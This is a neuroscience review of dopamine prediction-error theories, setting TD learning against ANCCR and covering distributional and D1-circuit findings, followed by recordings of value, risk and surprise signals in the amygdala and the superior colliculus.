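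During training, the first odour began to trigger dopamine release, omitting the stimulation caused a dip in dopamine, and expected stimulation had less effect than unexpected stimulation. Dopamine in one small region was enough to produce all three classic signs of prediction error. But the odour response and the dip were only about 5 per cent as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water.

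The team then looked for the source of the prediction. Most neurons in the striatum belong to one of two types, named D1 and D2 after their dopamine receptors. During training, D1 neurons responded more and more strongly to the odour that preceded stimulation, while the responses of D2 neurons did not change. The D1 neurons did not respond to the dopamine, so their activity resembled a value signal.

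In the most important experiment, Campbell and colleagues used light to activate D1 neurons in mice that had never done the task. Seven patterns of light made the neurons fire at a steady, rising or falling rate. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when D1 activity began and stopped firing when it ended. The burst is surprising because D1 neurons inhibit their targets. They probably cause it by inhibiting other cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons.

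A brief pulse of D1 activity excites dopamine neurons quickly and inhibits them more slowly. When D1 activity continues, the excitation from the latest moment combines with the inhibition left over from earlier ones. The result is roughly the current value minus the value a moment ago.

Dopamine activity in this circuit also reflects the discount factor, γ. If value stays constant at V and no reward comes, the TD error is γV − V, which is zero when γ is 1 and negative when γ is smaller. With V at 1 and γ at 0.9, the error is −0.1 at every step. The error is negative because value should rise as a discounted reward gets closer, but here it stays level. As predicted, dopamine activity settled below its baseline during steady stimulation, and it settled lower when the stimulation was stronger. Campbell and colleagues calculated a γ of 0.53 per second, which would make a reward one second away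 worth about half as much as an immediate one. Earlier estimates from dopamine neurons in other tasks were 0.56 and about 0.9.

To test whether the circuit matters for real rewards, the researchers injected muscimol into the lateral nucleus accumbens of mice that had learned to expect water after an odour. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the expected water grew, as expected if the dopamine neurons no longer received the prediction. The response to unexpected water did not change. The circuit therefore seems to supply the two value terms of the TD error. Information about the water itself, the reward term, must reach the dopamine neurons by another route.

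Daw makes a similar point in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026). He praises the study but says it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham notes that the mice were awake, so other regions could have contributed. He would also like to see the stimulation change an animal's choices, since Campbell and colleagues measured only facial movements.

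"Hardwired" may be too strong as well. The untrained mice were at least two months old and had been learning about food and water all their lives, so the experiment does not show that the circuit develops without experience. It places the subtraction somewhere between the firing of D1 neurons and the firing of dopamine neurons, but does not show that the dopamine neurons do the subtracting. Campbell and colleagues suspect that a network of several kinds of cell does it.

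### Many predictions at once

In the standard theory, all dopamine neurons share one prediction of the average reward. Distributional coding gives them different predictions. The idea came from AI research, where some agents learned better when they estimated the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues looked for these different predictions in recordings from mice that received drops of liquid of unpredictable size. Some dopamine neurons switched from a dip in firing to a burst at small drops, while others did so only at large ones.

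Such differences arise if cells weigh good and bad surprises differently. Suppose that a reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. An "optimistic" learner uses a learning rate of 0.3 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones. Its prediction V stops drifting when the upward and downward corrections balance:

0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × V, so V = 0.75

A "pessimistic" learner with the two rates swapped settles at a prediction of 0.25. If a reward of 0.5 arrives, the optimist's error is −0.25 and the pessimist's is +0.25. If the reward had always been 0.5, both would have settled at 0.5. The gap between their predictions therefore carries information about how variable the reward is.

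The Uchida laboratory has since found evidence of this code in the striatum. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, the researchers trained mice on odours that predicted rewards with different averages and, separately, different variability. Activity in the striatum reflected both. After they destroyed the dopamine inputs, the information about variability became disorganised, but the information about the average survived. D1 neurons mainly represented the upper end of the range of rewards and D2 neurons the lower end.

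Dopamine neurons may also differ in how steeply they discount the future. Campbell and colleagues suggest this could explain why people and animals do not discount at a constant rate. If half the cells have a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 per second and half have one of 0.5, a reward of 1 has an average value of 0.7 at a delay of one second, 0.53 at two and 0.43 at three. The average value falls by a smaller proportion each second, as it does in behavioural experiments.

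Both kinds of variety complicate the tests in the previous section. The same drop of juice can make one neuron fire more and another fire less, even when both signal prediction errors.

### ANCCR: learning by looking back

The most developed rival to the TD account is ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", from Vijay Mohan K. Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri gives the example of someone who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant, thinks back, blames the restaurant and avoids it from then on. An ANCCR learner likewise looks back for the cause of an outcome, instead of updating a forecast at every moment.

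Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, set out the model, which works roughly as follows:

1. Each cue leaves a memory trace that fades with time.
2. When a reward arrives, the animal registers how strong the cue's trace is and averages this over many rewards.
3. It subtracts the average strength of the trace at all times. If the result is positive, the cue comes before rewards more often than chance would explain.
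4. It converts this backward association into a forecast. If a tone came before 75 of the last 100 rewards, but there were 200 tones, the chance of a reward after a tone is 0.75 × 100/200 = 0.375.
5. It combines the backward and forward associations and allows for other possible causes. Dopamine signals the result, which indicates whether the present event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

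According to ANCCR, a cue that reliably comes before reward becomes important in its own right, so it too triggers dopamine and a search for causes. This would explain the dopamine burst at the light in the monkey experiment.

The two theories make the same predictions for most standard experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven experiments for which the predictions differ. They measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens in mice and reported that ANCCR predicted the results better in all eleven. The table gives six of the comparisons.

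| Experiment | Conventional TD prediction | ANCCR prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced mice get sucrose at random times | Response to sucrose falls slightly with experience | Response rises | Rose in every mouse |
| The gap since the last drop of sucrose varies | Smaller response after a long gap | Larger response after a long gap | Larger |
| The delay from cue to reward grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | Little change | No significant change |
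| Reward stops following the cue | Response to the cue disappears along with licking | Response outlasts licking | Outlasted licking |
| A second cue comes while the mouse is waiting for the first reward | Dip | Weaker but positive response | Weaker but positive |
| Two cues precede the reward, and the experimenters suppress dopamine neurons from the second cue onwards | No learning about the first cue | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

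The sucrose result is hard to reconcile with the TD account, because an uncued reward should never surprise an animal more than it does the first time. The mice licked up the sucrose eagerly from the first drop, which suggests that they didn't need time to discover it was good.

Jeong and colleagues also looked for the gradual shift of the error from the reward back to the cue and did not find it, but Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues did find it in another 2022 study. TD learning can produce either result, depending on the length of its eligibility traces.

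More recently, ANCCR correctly predicted how the speed of learning depends on the time between rewards. The model's memory traces have to last longer when rewards are rare, so an animal should learn ten times as much from each reward if rewards come a tenth as often. Dennis Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues tested this prediction in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. According to Nautilus, some mice heard a tone and got sugar water every 30 to 60 seconds, and others every 5 to 10 minutes. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* reports that both groups needed the same total time to learn, although the mice with the longer gaps had far fewer trials. Their dopamine response to the tone also took fewer trials to develop. A TD learner with a fixed learning rate would not show this pattern, though one could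 add a rule that raises the rate when rewards are rare.

The two camps disagree about that kind of repair. Uchida objects that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple TD models, and that ANCCR itself needs extra assumptions to produce larger dips after more likely rewards. When his group ran the published ANCCR code on the teleport experiment, the output did not match the dopamine recordings, although Jeong and colleagues had claimed it would.

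Namboodiri replies that "TD learning" is a family of models, and that a researcher who is free to choose how the animal divides time into states can fit almost any result. He cites the dopamine "ramps" that appear as a trained animal approaches a reward. In the original theory, an error late in the approach would raise the value of earlier moments until the error disappeared, so a stable ramp should be impossible. Theorists have modified TD models to produce ramps, but he thinks these models work so differently from the original that its successes should not count as evidence for them. Jeong and colleagues concede that a TD model with some untested choice of states might also fit their data.

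### Free water with and without warning

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, attempted a fairer test. They trained 30 mice to expect water after odour A, which was followed by water 75 per cent of the time. Water never followed odour B, and many other trials had neither odour nor water. One group of mice then began to receive water without an odour on these blank trials. Another group received the same amount of extra water, but always after a new odour, C.

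A common measure of contingency, the chance of water after odour A minus the chance of water on trials without it, fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups. The backward measure that ANCCR depends on was also the same for both groups, because odour A now preceded only half of all the water.

However, mice that got free water without warning licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. When odour C signalled the extra water, licking after odour A did not change and the dopamine response to it fell only a little.

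A TD model can explain this by the value just before the odour. In the model, the response to odour A is the prediction error, which is the value after the odour minus the value before it. If the value rises from 0.1 to 0.75, the error is 0.65. If unannounced water could now arrive at any moment, the value before the odour might rise to 0.4, and the error would fall to 0.35. When odour C announces the extra water, that water can come only after C has appeared and a delay has passed. The extra water is therefore always some way off before odour A, and discounting keeps the value low.

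This works only if the model represents the time between trials, which the simplest TD models do not. In the version that fitted best, the mouse guesses whether it is in an early part of the gap, when nothing will happen for a while, or a late part, when the next trial is near. Qian and colleagues had designed these states by hand, which left the model open to Namboodiri's complaint about flexibility, so they also used the TD error to train small neural networks on only the sequence of odours and water. The networks reproduced the main results and developed similar states.

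None of the 21,000 parameter combinations tried for ANCCR produced the right pattern. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, takes the study as confirmation that dopamine neurons signal TD errors.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which defends ANCCR, argues that this conclusion is premature. Odours A and C both came before the same water, so the mice may have come to treat them as partly the same cue. This combined cue still preceded every reward, which would have protected the association with odour A. Water given without a cue would have weakened both the association with odour A and the one with the combined cue.

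The suggestion is plausible, and Qian and colleagues' networks offer it some indirect support, because they came to represent odours A and C in nearly the same way. But it was added to ANCCR after the result was known, so it is open to the complaint Namboodiri makes about TD models. Qian and colleagues' model makes a further testable prediction, that the dopamine response to odour A should fall more if the water follows odour C sooner.

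The TD account currently explains the teleports, the graded dips and the free water better than ANCCR does, but ANCCR predicted the effect of spacing in advance. The theories are also more similar than the argument suggests. Namboodiri told Mesa that ANCCR, too, involves a difference in value between the present state and the previous one, so the D1 circuit does not rule it out.

### Errors about something other than value

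Garr, Cheng and colleagues, in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, trained rats on pairs of cues and rewards, then weakened one pairing by giving extra rewards of that kind. The rats responded less to that cue, and the dopamine response to the cue and its reward also decreased. A single number for value cannot easily explain this result, because if dopamine neurons compared only total value, the extra rewards should reduce the response to every cue. Qian and colleagues report that their TD model can reproduce the result, as ANCCR can.

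Dopamine neurons can respond to a change in a reward's identity even when its value stays the same. In 2017 Yuji Takahashi, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues trained rats to expect chocolate- or vanilla-flavoured milk, which the rats liked equally. When the flavour unexpectedly changed, dopamine neurons increased their firing. Thorsten Kahnt and Schoenbaum argue in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) that dopamine errors help animals learn associations that go beyond value. If an animal had learned only a lever's value, and not that the lever brought salt, it would not know to press the lever when it became short of salt.

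Other dopamine signals have even less to do with reward. In mice, some dopamine fibres in the tail of the striatum respond to threats but not rewards, and seem to teach the animal to avoid danger. Another laboratory has found dopamine signals there that reflect prediction errors about actions. In songbirds, dopamine neurons signal mistakes in the bird's own song. But when a female called to a male, his dopamine neurons responded to her call and stopped responding to his song and to water, so what counts as a reward evidently depends on the situation.

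Erin Calipari of Vanderbilt University thinks novelty explains dopamine release better than reward does. Her group found that dopamine release in mice increased in response to foot shocks as well as pleasant events, and most in response to new stimuli. A sudden flash can also excite dopamine neurons through a fast route from the superior colliculus. An experiment by Campbell and colleagues suggests that novelty and value signals reach dopamine neurons separately. When they silenced the nucleus accumbens with muscimol, the response to a familiar odour that predicted water fell, but the response to a new odour did not.

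### Learning or moving

The most radical objection is that dopamine neurons control what the animal is doing and that their firing resembles a prediction error only as a by-product. Animals lean, lick and strain differently when a reward is expected, surprising or missing. Konstantin Bakhurin and colleagues (2025) measured the small forces that mice exerted while their heads were held still. Some dopamine neurons fired before the mice pushed forwards and others before they pushed backwards, whether or not the mice expected the reward. The researchers concluded that changes in force could account for the usual evidence for prediction errors, including the responses to surprising and omitted rewards.

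Few older studies measured force, so it is hard to know how many have this problem. However, Campbell and colleagues' results are difficult to explain by movement alone. Some of their mice developed the new dopamine responses without any detectable change in facial movement after the odour. Under muscimol, mouth movements increased after both expected and unexpected water, but the dopamine response increased only after expected water. Video of the face could still have missed a push against the head restraint, but a movement-based account would also have to explain why activating D1 neurons in untrained mice produces something so close to a TD subtraction.

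Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that bursts of dopamine both change what an animal learns about a cue and help drive its response to it. If so, a correlation between dopamine and movement is not evidence against dopamine being a teaching signal, and suppressing dopamine during a task can impair behaviour even when the animal has learned normally. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change dopamine during training and test the animal later, with its dopamine neurons working normally.

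## Recordings from the amygdala in animals

If a neuron in a monkey's amygdala fires when the monkey sees a picture that predicts juice, it may be responding to the expected juice or only to the picture. To separate the two, Paton, Belova and colleagues (2006), in *The primate amygdala represents the positive and negative value of visual stimuli*, showed two monkeys abstract images one at a time. After a short gap, one image was followed by juice, another by a puff of air to the face and a third by nothing. During the gap, the monkeys learned to lick at the spout when they expected juice and close their eyes when they expected a puff. The researchers then swapped the outcomes of the juice and puff images without warning, so that the same images predicted different outcomes.

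They followed 196 neurons through the swap, and 100 of them changed their firing with the value of the images. Of these, 61 fired more when an image meant juice and 39 when it meant a puff. The two kinds were mixed together with no obvious clusters. In one cell, value explained 65 per cent of the variation in firing and image identity explained 8 per cent. Identity had a significant effect on many cells, but mainly while the image was on the screen. During the gap, most of the signal reflected value.

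The swap also changed the monkeys' licking and eye closure, but Paton and colleagues found no sign that the cells' firing followed either behaviour. On average, a cell's firing and the monkey's behaviour changed less than two trials apart. Cells tended to change early when the monkey learned early, although in one monkey this correlation was very weak while the image was visible.

The value signal appeared within about 200 milliseconds of the image. Paton and colleagues take this speed as a hint that the amygdala works out the value itself. But they add that the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, seems to update its signals about as fast.

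A preprint by Peter, Kim and DiCarlo (2026), *An image computable characterization of the non conditioned linkage of visual drive*, reports that a cell's preference for good or bad outcomes correlates with the kinds of image that excite it without conditioning. Learning can change a cell's response to a picture, as the reversal shows, but its visual tuning may still influence whether it comes to signal good or bad value.

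### The value of the whole situation

In 2008 Belova, Paton and Daniel Salzman argued that amygdala cells, like a critic, track the value of the animal's whole situation, which they called "state value". A picture is only one part of that situation. If they are right, any event that improves the animal's prospects should shift a given cell's firing in the same direction, so a cell that fires more for the juice image should also fire more when the juice arrives.

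The 2006 recordings fit this idea imperfectly. Of the 61 cells that preferred the juice image, 34 increased their firing at the air puff and only 23 at the juice. These counts do not show how large the responses were, so a cell could have responded to both outcomes but more strongly to the juice. Still, a cell's response to an image was clearly a poor predictor of whether it would respond to the outcome.

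*Functions of primate amygdala neurons in economic decisions and social decision simulation* (Grabenhorst and Schultz, 2021) reviews several experiments that test in other ways whether these cells signal value. In one experiment, one picture signalled that juice would arrive when the picture disappeared, and another signalled that juice could arrive at any time while the picture was visible. Some cells gradually increased their firing towards the end of the first picture and showed a smaller, steady increase during the second. Discounted value should behave roughly like this, because it rises as a reward gets closer. In the simplest TD model, the prediction error would stay at zero throughout a familiar wait.

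Another experiment varied how often juice came when no picture was showing. Many cells stopped responding to a picture once juice was just as frequent without it, although juice still followed the picture as often as before. Qian and colleagues found a similar effect of free water on dopamine. Both value and TD error can explain the result, because the picture no longer changes what the monkey can expect. The two should differ between pictures, when free juice should raise a value cell's firing but leave an error cell at its baseline.

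The effect of the alternatives is harder to explain with a simple critic. According to Grabenhorst and Schultz, many cells respond to a reward's rank among those currently available. The picture for a medium reward produces a strong response when the only other reward is smaller, and a weak one when the other is larger. A critic that stores absolute amounts would not produce this pattern, but an error signal would. If one picture signals two drops and the other signals one, the monkey expects 1.5 drops on average, so the error for the two-drop picture is +0.5. If the other signals three, the average is 2.5 and the error is −0.5. A value signal could also produce this pattern if the amygdala rescaled it to the range of rewards on offer.

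### From values to choices

Some amygdala cells appear to do more than evaluate, which is all a critic does. In *Neuronal activity in the primate amygdala during economic choice*, Jezzini and Padoa-Schioppa (2020) recorded from the basolateral amygdala while monkeys chose between different juices in varying amounts. About a third of the cells responded to the task. Some of these signalled the value of one of the offers, some signalled the value of the chosen offer, and others signalled which juice the monkey had chosen. Their firing was sustained, unlike that of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, and this is evidence against a brief error signal.

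Grabenhorst, Schultz and their colleagues used a task in which a monkey could drink its juice now ("spend") or leave it to grow over several trials ("save"). A cue showed the interest rate, and the monkeys saved for longer when the rate was high. The firing of many cells predicted whether the monkey would save or spend on the current trial, whichever side of the screen it had to look at. In some cells, the firing first reflected the value of an option and, later in the same trial, the coming choice.

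This alone does not rule out a critic, because a monkey's prospects change once it has decided to spend, and a value signal would therefore also differ between the two choices. But the value of the chosen option did not explain the choice signals, and many of them disappeared when the computer dictated the choice, even though the monkey could still expect juice. This is good evidence for a signal related to deciding. The decision may not depend on that signal, however, because monkeys can still choose between objects of stable value when a drug silences the amygdala.

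Other cells reflected plans that extended over several trials. Some signalled how many times the monkey was going to save before spending, and others signalled how much the whole sequence was worth to it. Longer sequences were not always worth more, because they brought more juice but also a longer wait. The value signal was highest for sequences of six trials, which the animals preferred. A further group of cells tracked progress. Their firing rose over 60 to 90 seconds of saving until the monkey spent, and it rose more steeply when the monkey was going to stop saving sooner.

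In *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* (2019), two monkeys took turns choosing between objects on a shared screen, and each could learn from the other's choices. One cell in the lateral nucleus fired strongly for an object while the partner was being rewarded for choosing it, and gradually stopped after the reward odds changed. When the recorded monkey began choosing between the same objects, the cell continued to track their value. A learner with such a signal can update its values without receiving any reward itself.

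The activity of a different group of cells predicted the partner's choice just before the partner moved, but not the recorded monkey's own choice. Grabenhorst and Schultz, who call these cells simulation neurons, built a network model in which the same object values feed two decision circuits, one for the monkey's own choice and one for its partner's. The model reproduces the main firing patterns, so such a circuit is possible. The suggestion that these cells let a monkey reconstruct its partner's mental state goes well beyond the recordings, which show only that the cells' activity predicts what the partner will choose.

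### Probability, magnitude and risk

The value of a gamble depends on the probability and size of the reward. Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza (2025), in *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes*, showed monkeys these one at a time to see how amygdala cells combine them. The first cue showed one of three probabilities, and the second showed one of five amounts of juice. The monkeys made no choices, which kept decision signals out of the recordings. The probability cue was either a coloured pattern or a black-and-white disc divided into sectors, so the researchers could check whether a cell was responding to the probability or to the cue's appearance.

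From the probability p and the amount m, a monkey could in principle work out the expected value and the risk of a reward. The expected value is p × m. The risk, which economists define here as variance, is p × (1 − p) × m² if the alternative is no reward. Two drops with a probability of 0.5 and four drops with a probability of 0.25 both have an expected value of 1, but the risk is 1 for the two drops and 3 for the four.

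The table shows how many of the 483 cells signalled each quantity. A cell could signal more than one.

| Quantity | Cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, in at least one cue format | 148 | 30% |
| Probability, with the same sign in both formats | 70 | 15% |
| Amount | 121 | 25% |
| Risk, from probability and amount together | 99 | 20% |
| Whether expected value rose at the second cue | 36 | 7% |
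| Expected value | 30 | 6% |

These shares are probably higher than in the amygdala as a whole, because the researchers sampled about 1,000 cells and mostly kept those that seemed to respond to something in the task.

Of the 121 cells that signalled amount, 69 had already signalled probability on the same trial. When the researchers showed the amount first in a control task, the order of the signals reversed. These signals look like steps in a calculation of value. But the result, expected value, was almost absent from single cells, since only 30 signalled it, no more than chance would produce. Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza link the 36 cells in the row above to the earlier reports of state value, but those cells are also a small minority.

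The researchers could still recover expected value from the population by multiplying the average response of the probability cells by that of the amount cells. The product followed expected value closely and matched the monkeys' preferences in separate choice tests. Because the researchers did the multiplication themselves, the result shows only that the amygdala supplies the signals another region would need to calculate expected value.

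The shortage of expected-value cells may be due to the task. The same laboratory had previously found cells that combined probability and amount when the monkey saw both at once and had to choose. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo later tested whether the cells put the two attributes on a common scale. Under the continuity axiom, a basic assumption of economic choice theory, anyone who ranks three gambles must find some mixture of the best and the worst exactly as attractive as the middle one. The researchers identified these mixtures from the monkeys' choices. Cues that were equally attractive to a monkey produced equal responses in its amygdala cells, even when one varied the probability and the other the amount. During choices, cells also combined the two attributes directly.

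The risk signals are more surprising, because no cue showed risk and nobody had trained the monkeys to work it out. The best evidence comes from 33 cells that signalled risk at both cues. At the first cue, they distinguished a probability of 0.5 from both 0.25 and 0.75, and a cell that followed only probability could not do this. At the second cue, they reflected the risk of the full gamble. The evidence from other cells is less clear because large rewards were also riskier in this task. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data, 95 of the 99 risk cells still signalled risk in most samples, but only 38 did so without also signalling amount.

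Both monkeys were more likely to abandon a trial by looking away when the risk was high. In the choice tests, however, they tended to favour risky options, though one did so only when the probability of reward was low.

Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza also compared the lateral and basolateral nuclei, both part of what rodent researchers call the basolateral amygdala. In both nuclei, a computer program trained to read probability from activity at the first cue could read amount from activity at the second. A program trained on amount could read probability only in the lateral nucleus, which suggests that the value code there is more general. Population activity patterns reflected risk only in the basolateral nucleus.

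### Surprise in rats and monkeys

Matthew Roesch and colleagues (2010) found a quite different signal in the basolateral amygdala of rats. Some cells fired more both when a well's reward was better than the rat expected and when it was worse. In the experiment, as described in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, one odour indicated that the reward was in the left-hand well and another that it was in the right-hand well. The researchers made the rewards better or worse than expected by changing their size or timing at the start of each block of trials.

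This pattern matches unsigned surprise, not a signed error. Physical salience cannot explain the result, because the cells also fired more when an expected reward failed to arrive, according to *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses*, a review from Roesch's group. Another laboratory saw a similar increase when rats stopped receiving a reward they had learned to expect. Licking is an unlikely cause, since a larger reward and a missing one should change licking in opposite directions.

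*The Dopamine Prediction Error* links the rat cells to the surprise-driven learning rate of the Pearce-Hall model, because the cells' signal combined surprise over several trials. A running average of surprise would also avoid a fault in the original model, in which animals lose interest in a cue too quickly. For example, if surprise after a change is 1, 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34 on four successive trials, an average that starts at zero and gives each new surprise a weight of 0.3 would be 0.3, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.41. The average peaks on the third trial, two trials after surprise does.

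The timing of the amygdala responses within a trial fits a learning rate less well. A learning rate should apply when the next cue appears, but the amygdala cells responded when the reward was due. *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* contrasts them with cells in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, which became more active before the events of later trials. The amygdala may therefore detect the surprise, and the cingulate cortex may direct the extra attention. In monkeys learning about unpleasant outcomes, signals of unsigned surprise appear to pass from the amygdala to the cingulate cortex.

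Some amygdala cells in monkeys also respond to surprise. Belova and colleagues found cells that fired more strongly to both juice and air puffs when these were unexpected. *The amygdala*, a review of research on pleasure and pain, distinguishes these cells from others that respond according to whether the outcome is good or bad. Expectation affected both groups, and their firing declined as the monkeys learned what each picture meant. Value and surprise can therefore influence the same cell.

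Peck and Salzman (2014) found a more direct link between the amygdala and attention in *Amygdala neural activity reflects spatial attention towards stimuli promising reward*. Amygdala activity reflected where a monkey was directing its attention, whether that place promised a reward or threatened a puff of air.

### Which readings survive

A signed TD error is the weakest candidate for the amygdala's main signal. It could explain why cells respond to a reward's rank, but not why firing continues through a wait or rises when a reward is missing. Some cells may still carry such an error.

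The best-supported view is that amygdala cells signal value. About half the cells in the reversal experiment tracked value, and other cells tracked its timing, its dependence on background reward and its transfer from a partner's experience to the monkey's own. But the amygdala does not look like a textbook critic, which computes a single value for the current situation. In the 2025 task, most cells carried components of value rather than the total, and in choice tasks some went on to signal the decision.

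Risk signals are hard to distinguish from learning-rate signals because variance, the measure of risk, is the average squared prediction error. A cue with a reward probability of 0.5 is the riskiest and, for a given amount, also has the most surprising history. A cell whose firing reflected how surprising each cue had been would therefore look like a risk cell at the first cue. It would be less likely to do so at the second, where risk depends on the combination of probability and amount. The 33 cells that signalled risk at both cues are therefore evidence for a risk signal rather than a learning-rate signal, though they come from only two monkeys.

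The recordings best fit a mixture in which different but overlapping groups of cells signal value, its components, risk and surprise. It is less certain that a single animal's amygdala carries all these signals under the same conditions, because the clearest value signals come from monkeys looking at pictures with reliable outcomes, and the clearest surprise signals come from rats whose rewards kept changing. To find out whether these signals come from different cells or from the same cells under different conditions, researchers would have to record the same neurons during a reversal, across a range of reward probabilities and when an expected reward is omitted.

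## Recordings from the tectum

The superior colliculus plays a large part in controlling where a mammal looks next. Each neuron in its upper layers responds to one patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring patches, so together they form a map of what the animal sees. The deeper layers combine several senses and also contain a map of movements. The sensory and movement maps line up across the layers (Farrow, Isa and colleagues, 2019, *The Superior Colliculus/Tectum*), so strong firing at the point that represents 10 degrees to the right triggers a jump of the eyes, or saccade, 10 degrees to the right.

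Many researchers describe the colliculus as a priority map. *Attention modulates stimulus representations in neural feature dimension maps* sets out a theory in which the priority of a place combines the physical salience of what is there with its relevance to the animal's goals, and the place with the highest priority is selected. If salience and relevance simply add up, a dull berry with a salience of 1 and a relevance of 4 would have a higher priority than a flashing light with a salience of 3 and no relevance. A brighter flash, with a salience of 6, would have a higher priority than the berry.

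In many models, active neurons win the competition by suppressing neurons elsewhere on the map. The basal ganglia also influence the outcome through the substantia nigra pars reticulata, whose neurons lie next to dopamine neurons but inhibit the colliculus. A pause in their firing makes a saccade easier. Gopal and Hikosaka (2025), in *Multiple groups of neurons in the superior colliculus convert value signals*, describe cells inside the colliculus that may inhibit saccades in a similar way. These cells fired about 22 times a second at rest, slowed to about 12 when an object appeared, and reached their lowest rate some 33 milliseconds before the saccade.

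### Expected reward and remembered reward

In 2003 Ikeda and Hikosaka reported that reward changes how visual neurons in the monkey colliculus respond. Monkeys made saccades to targets in different positions. Only one position earned a large reward, and that position changed after each block of about 30 trials. When the position with the large reward lay in their receptive fields, some neurons fired faster even before the target appeared. Others responded more strongly to the target, from the start of the response.

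Griggs, Amita and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Neurons in the Superior Colliculus Discriminate Many Objects*, studied objects whose reward value never changed. They trained three monkeys for more than ten days to look at colourful computer-generated shapes. Half of the shapes ("good" objects) brought a lot of juice, and the other half ("bad" objects) brought a little. Each monkey learned at least 72 shapes, randomly assigned to the two groups, so the good ones were probably not just brighter or larger.

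The recordings took place on days when the monkey did not train on the same shapes. The monkey looked at a central dot while shapes flashed in the neuron's receptive field, and it got the same amount of juice at the end whichever shapes had appeared. Of 84 visually responsive neurons, 41 responded differently to good and bad objects, and all 41 responded more strongly to the good ones.

These neurons reflected what the objects had been worth in the past. Neither kind of object now affected the juice, so a neuron that signalled the current reward should have responded equally to both. One neuron still preferred good objects 58 days after the last training with them. Its preference scored 0.69, meaning that a randomly chosen response to a good object would be larger than one to a bad object about 69 per cent of the time. For one set of shapes, several neurons together still scored 0.63 after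 470 days.

The neurons' first response peaked 56 to 72 milliseconds after a shape came on, but their responses to good and bad objects began to differ only at 95, 110 and 145 milliseconds in the three monkeys. Gopal and Hikosaka later found the same delay in 520 neurons while two monkeys made saccades to the objects. Value had little effect on the first peak, at about 42 milliseconds, but it changed a second peak at about 106 milliseconds and the burst before the saccade. The monkeys' saccades to good objects began after 186 milliseconds on average, compared with 211 for bad ones, and were slightly faster.

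In the 2003 experiment, the effect of reward came earlier, probably because the monkeys already knew which position was well rewarded. When the reward depended on an object instead, monkeys had to identify the object before they could know its value.

### Where the value comes from

Griggs and colleagues think that the basal ganglia supply the value of familiar objects. Neurons in the tail of the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum, learn which objects are good. They act on the pars reticulata, whose neurons inhibit the colliculus. Those neurons fire less for good objects, which reduces the inhibition, and more for bad ones, which increases it. The value signal in this circuit starts at around 100 milliseconds, about when value begins to affect the colliculus. A separate circuit from the head of the caudate nucleus carries values that change quickly, and it could explain the 2003 results.

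If this is right, the colliculus uses value without computing it. But the evidence is circumstantial, because two signals that appear at about the same time could both come from a third area. Several areas of cortex distinguish good objects from bad ones and send fibres to the colliculus, although mostly to deeper layers than the ones Griggs and colleagues believe they recorded from. In the other direction, Zhang, Dufour and colleagues report in *The superior colliculus gates dopamine responses to conditioned stimuli* that collicular neurons come to respond to a light that predicts reward and then drive the response of dopamine neurons.

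It is also uncertain whether these signals represent value. Good objects attract attention, and attention alone makes collicular neurons fire more. Gopal and Hikosaka acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of value from that of attention, or from that of the monkey's motivation to get the juice. Separating value from motivation or salience requires something unpleasant, such as a cue that signals a long wait before the next trial.

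### What mice feel with their whiskers

Research on mice gives some idea of how much these signals depend on having something to choose. In *Stimulus selection enhances value-modulated somatosensory processing in the superior colliculus* (Chu, Chinta and colleagues, 2025), mice touched an object with one of two neighbouring whiskers. They got water if they licked after a touch with the first whisker, but had to run two to four times the usual distance to start the next trial if they licked after a touch with the second.

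In the part of the cortex that maps the whiskers, 42 per cent of the responsive neurons preferred the rewarded whisker, compared with 70 per cent in the colliculus. The preference appeared within 50 milliseconds of the touch, while mice almost always took more than 300 milliseconds to lick, so licking cannot explain it. The preference then grew, largely because a touch with the unrewarded whisker soon made many neurons fire below their resting rate.

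Other mice got water for licking after a touch with either whisker. Their collicular neurons split almost evenly, with 52 per cent preferring one whisker and 48 per cent the other, and the typical preference was much weaker. The preference for the rewarded whisker also weakened when Chu and colleagues took away the mice's opportunity to act on the touch. This weakening would be expected in a priority map, because the touch no longer called for a response, but not in neurons that simply encoded the whisker's history of reward, which was the same.

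Visual responses in mice also depend on learning. In *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus*, Wang, Quaia and colleagues (2026) trained three groups of mice to treat the same images as relevant to different degrees. Signs of attention in the neurons' firing depended on this training, most strongly in the deep layers.

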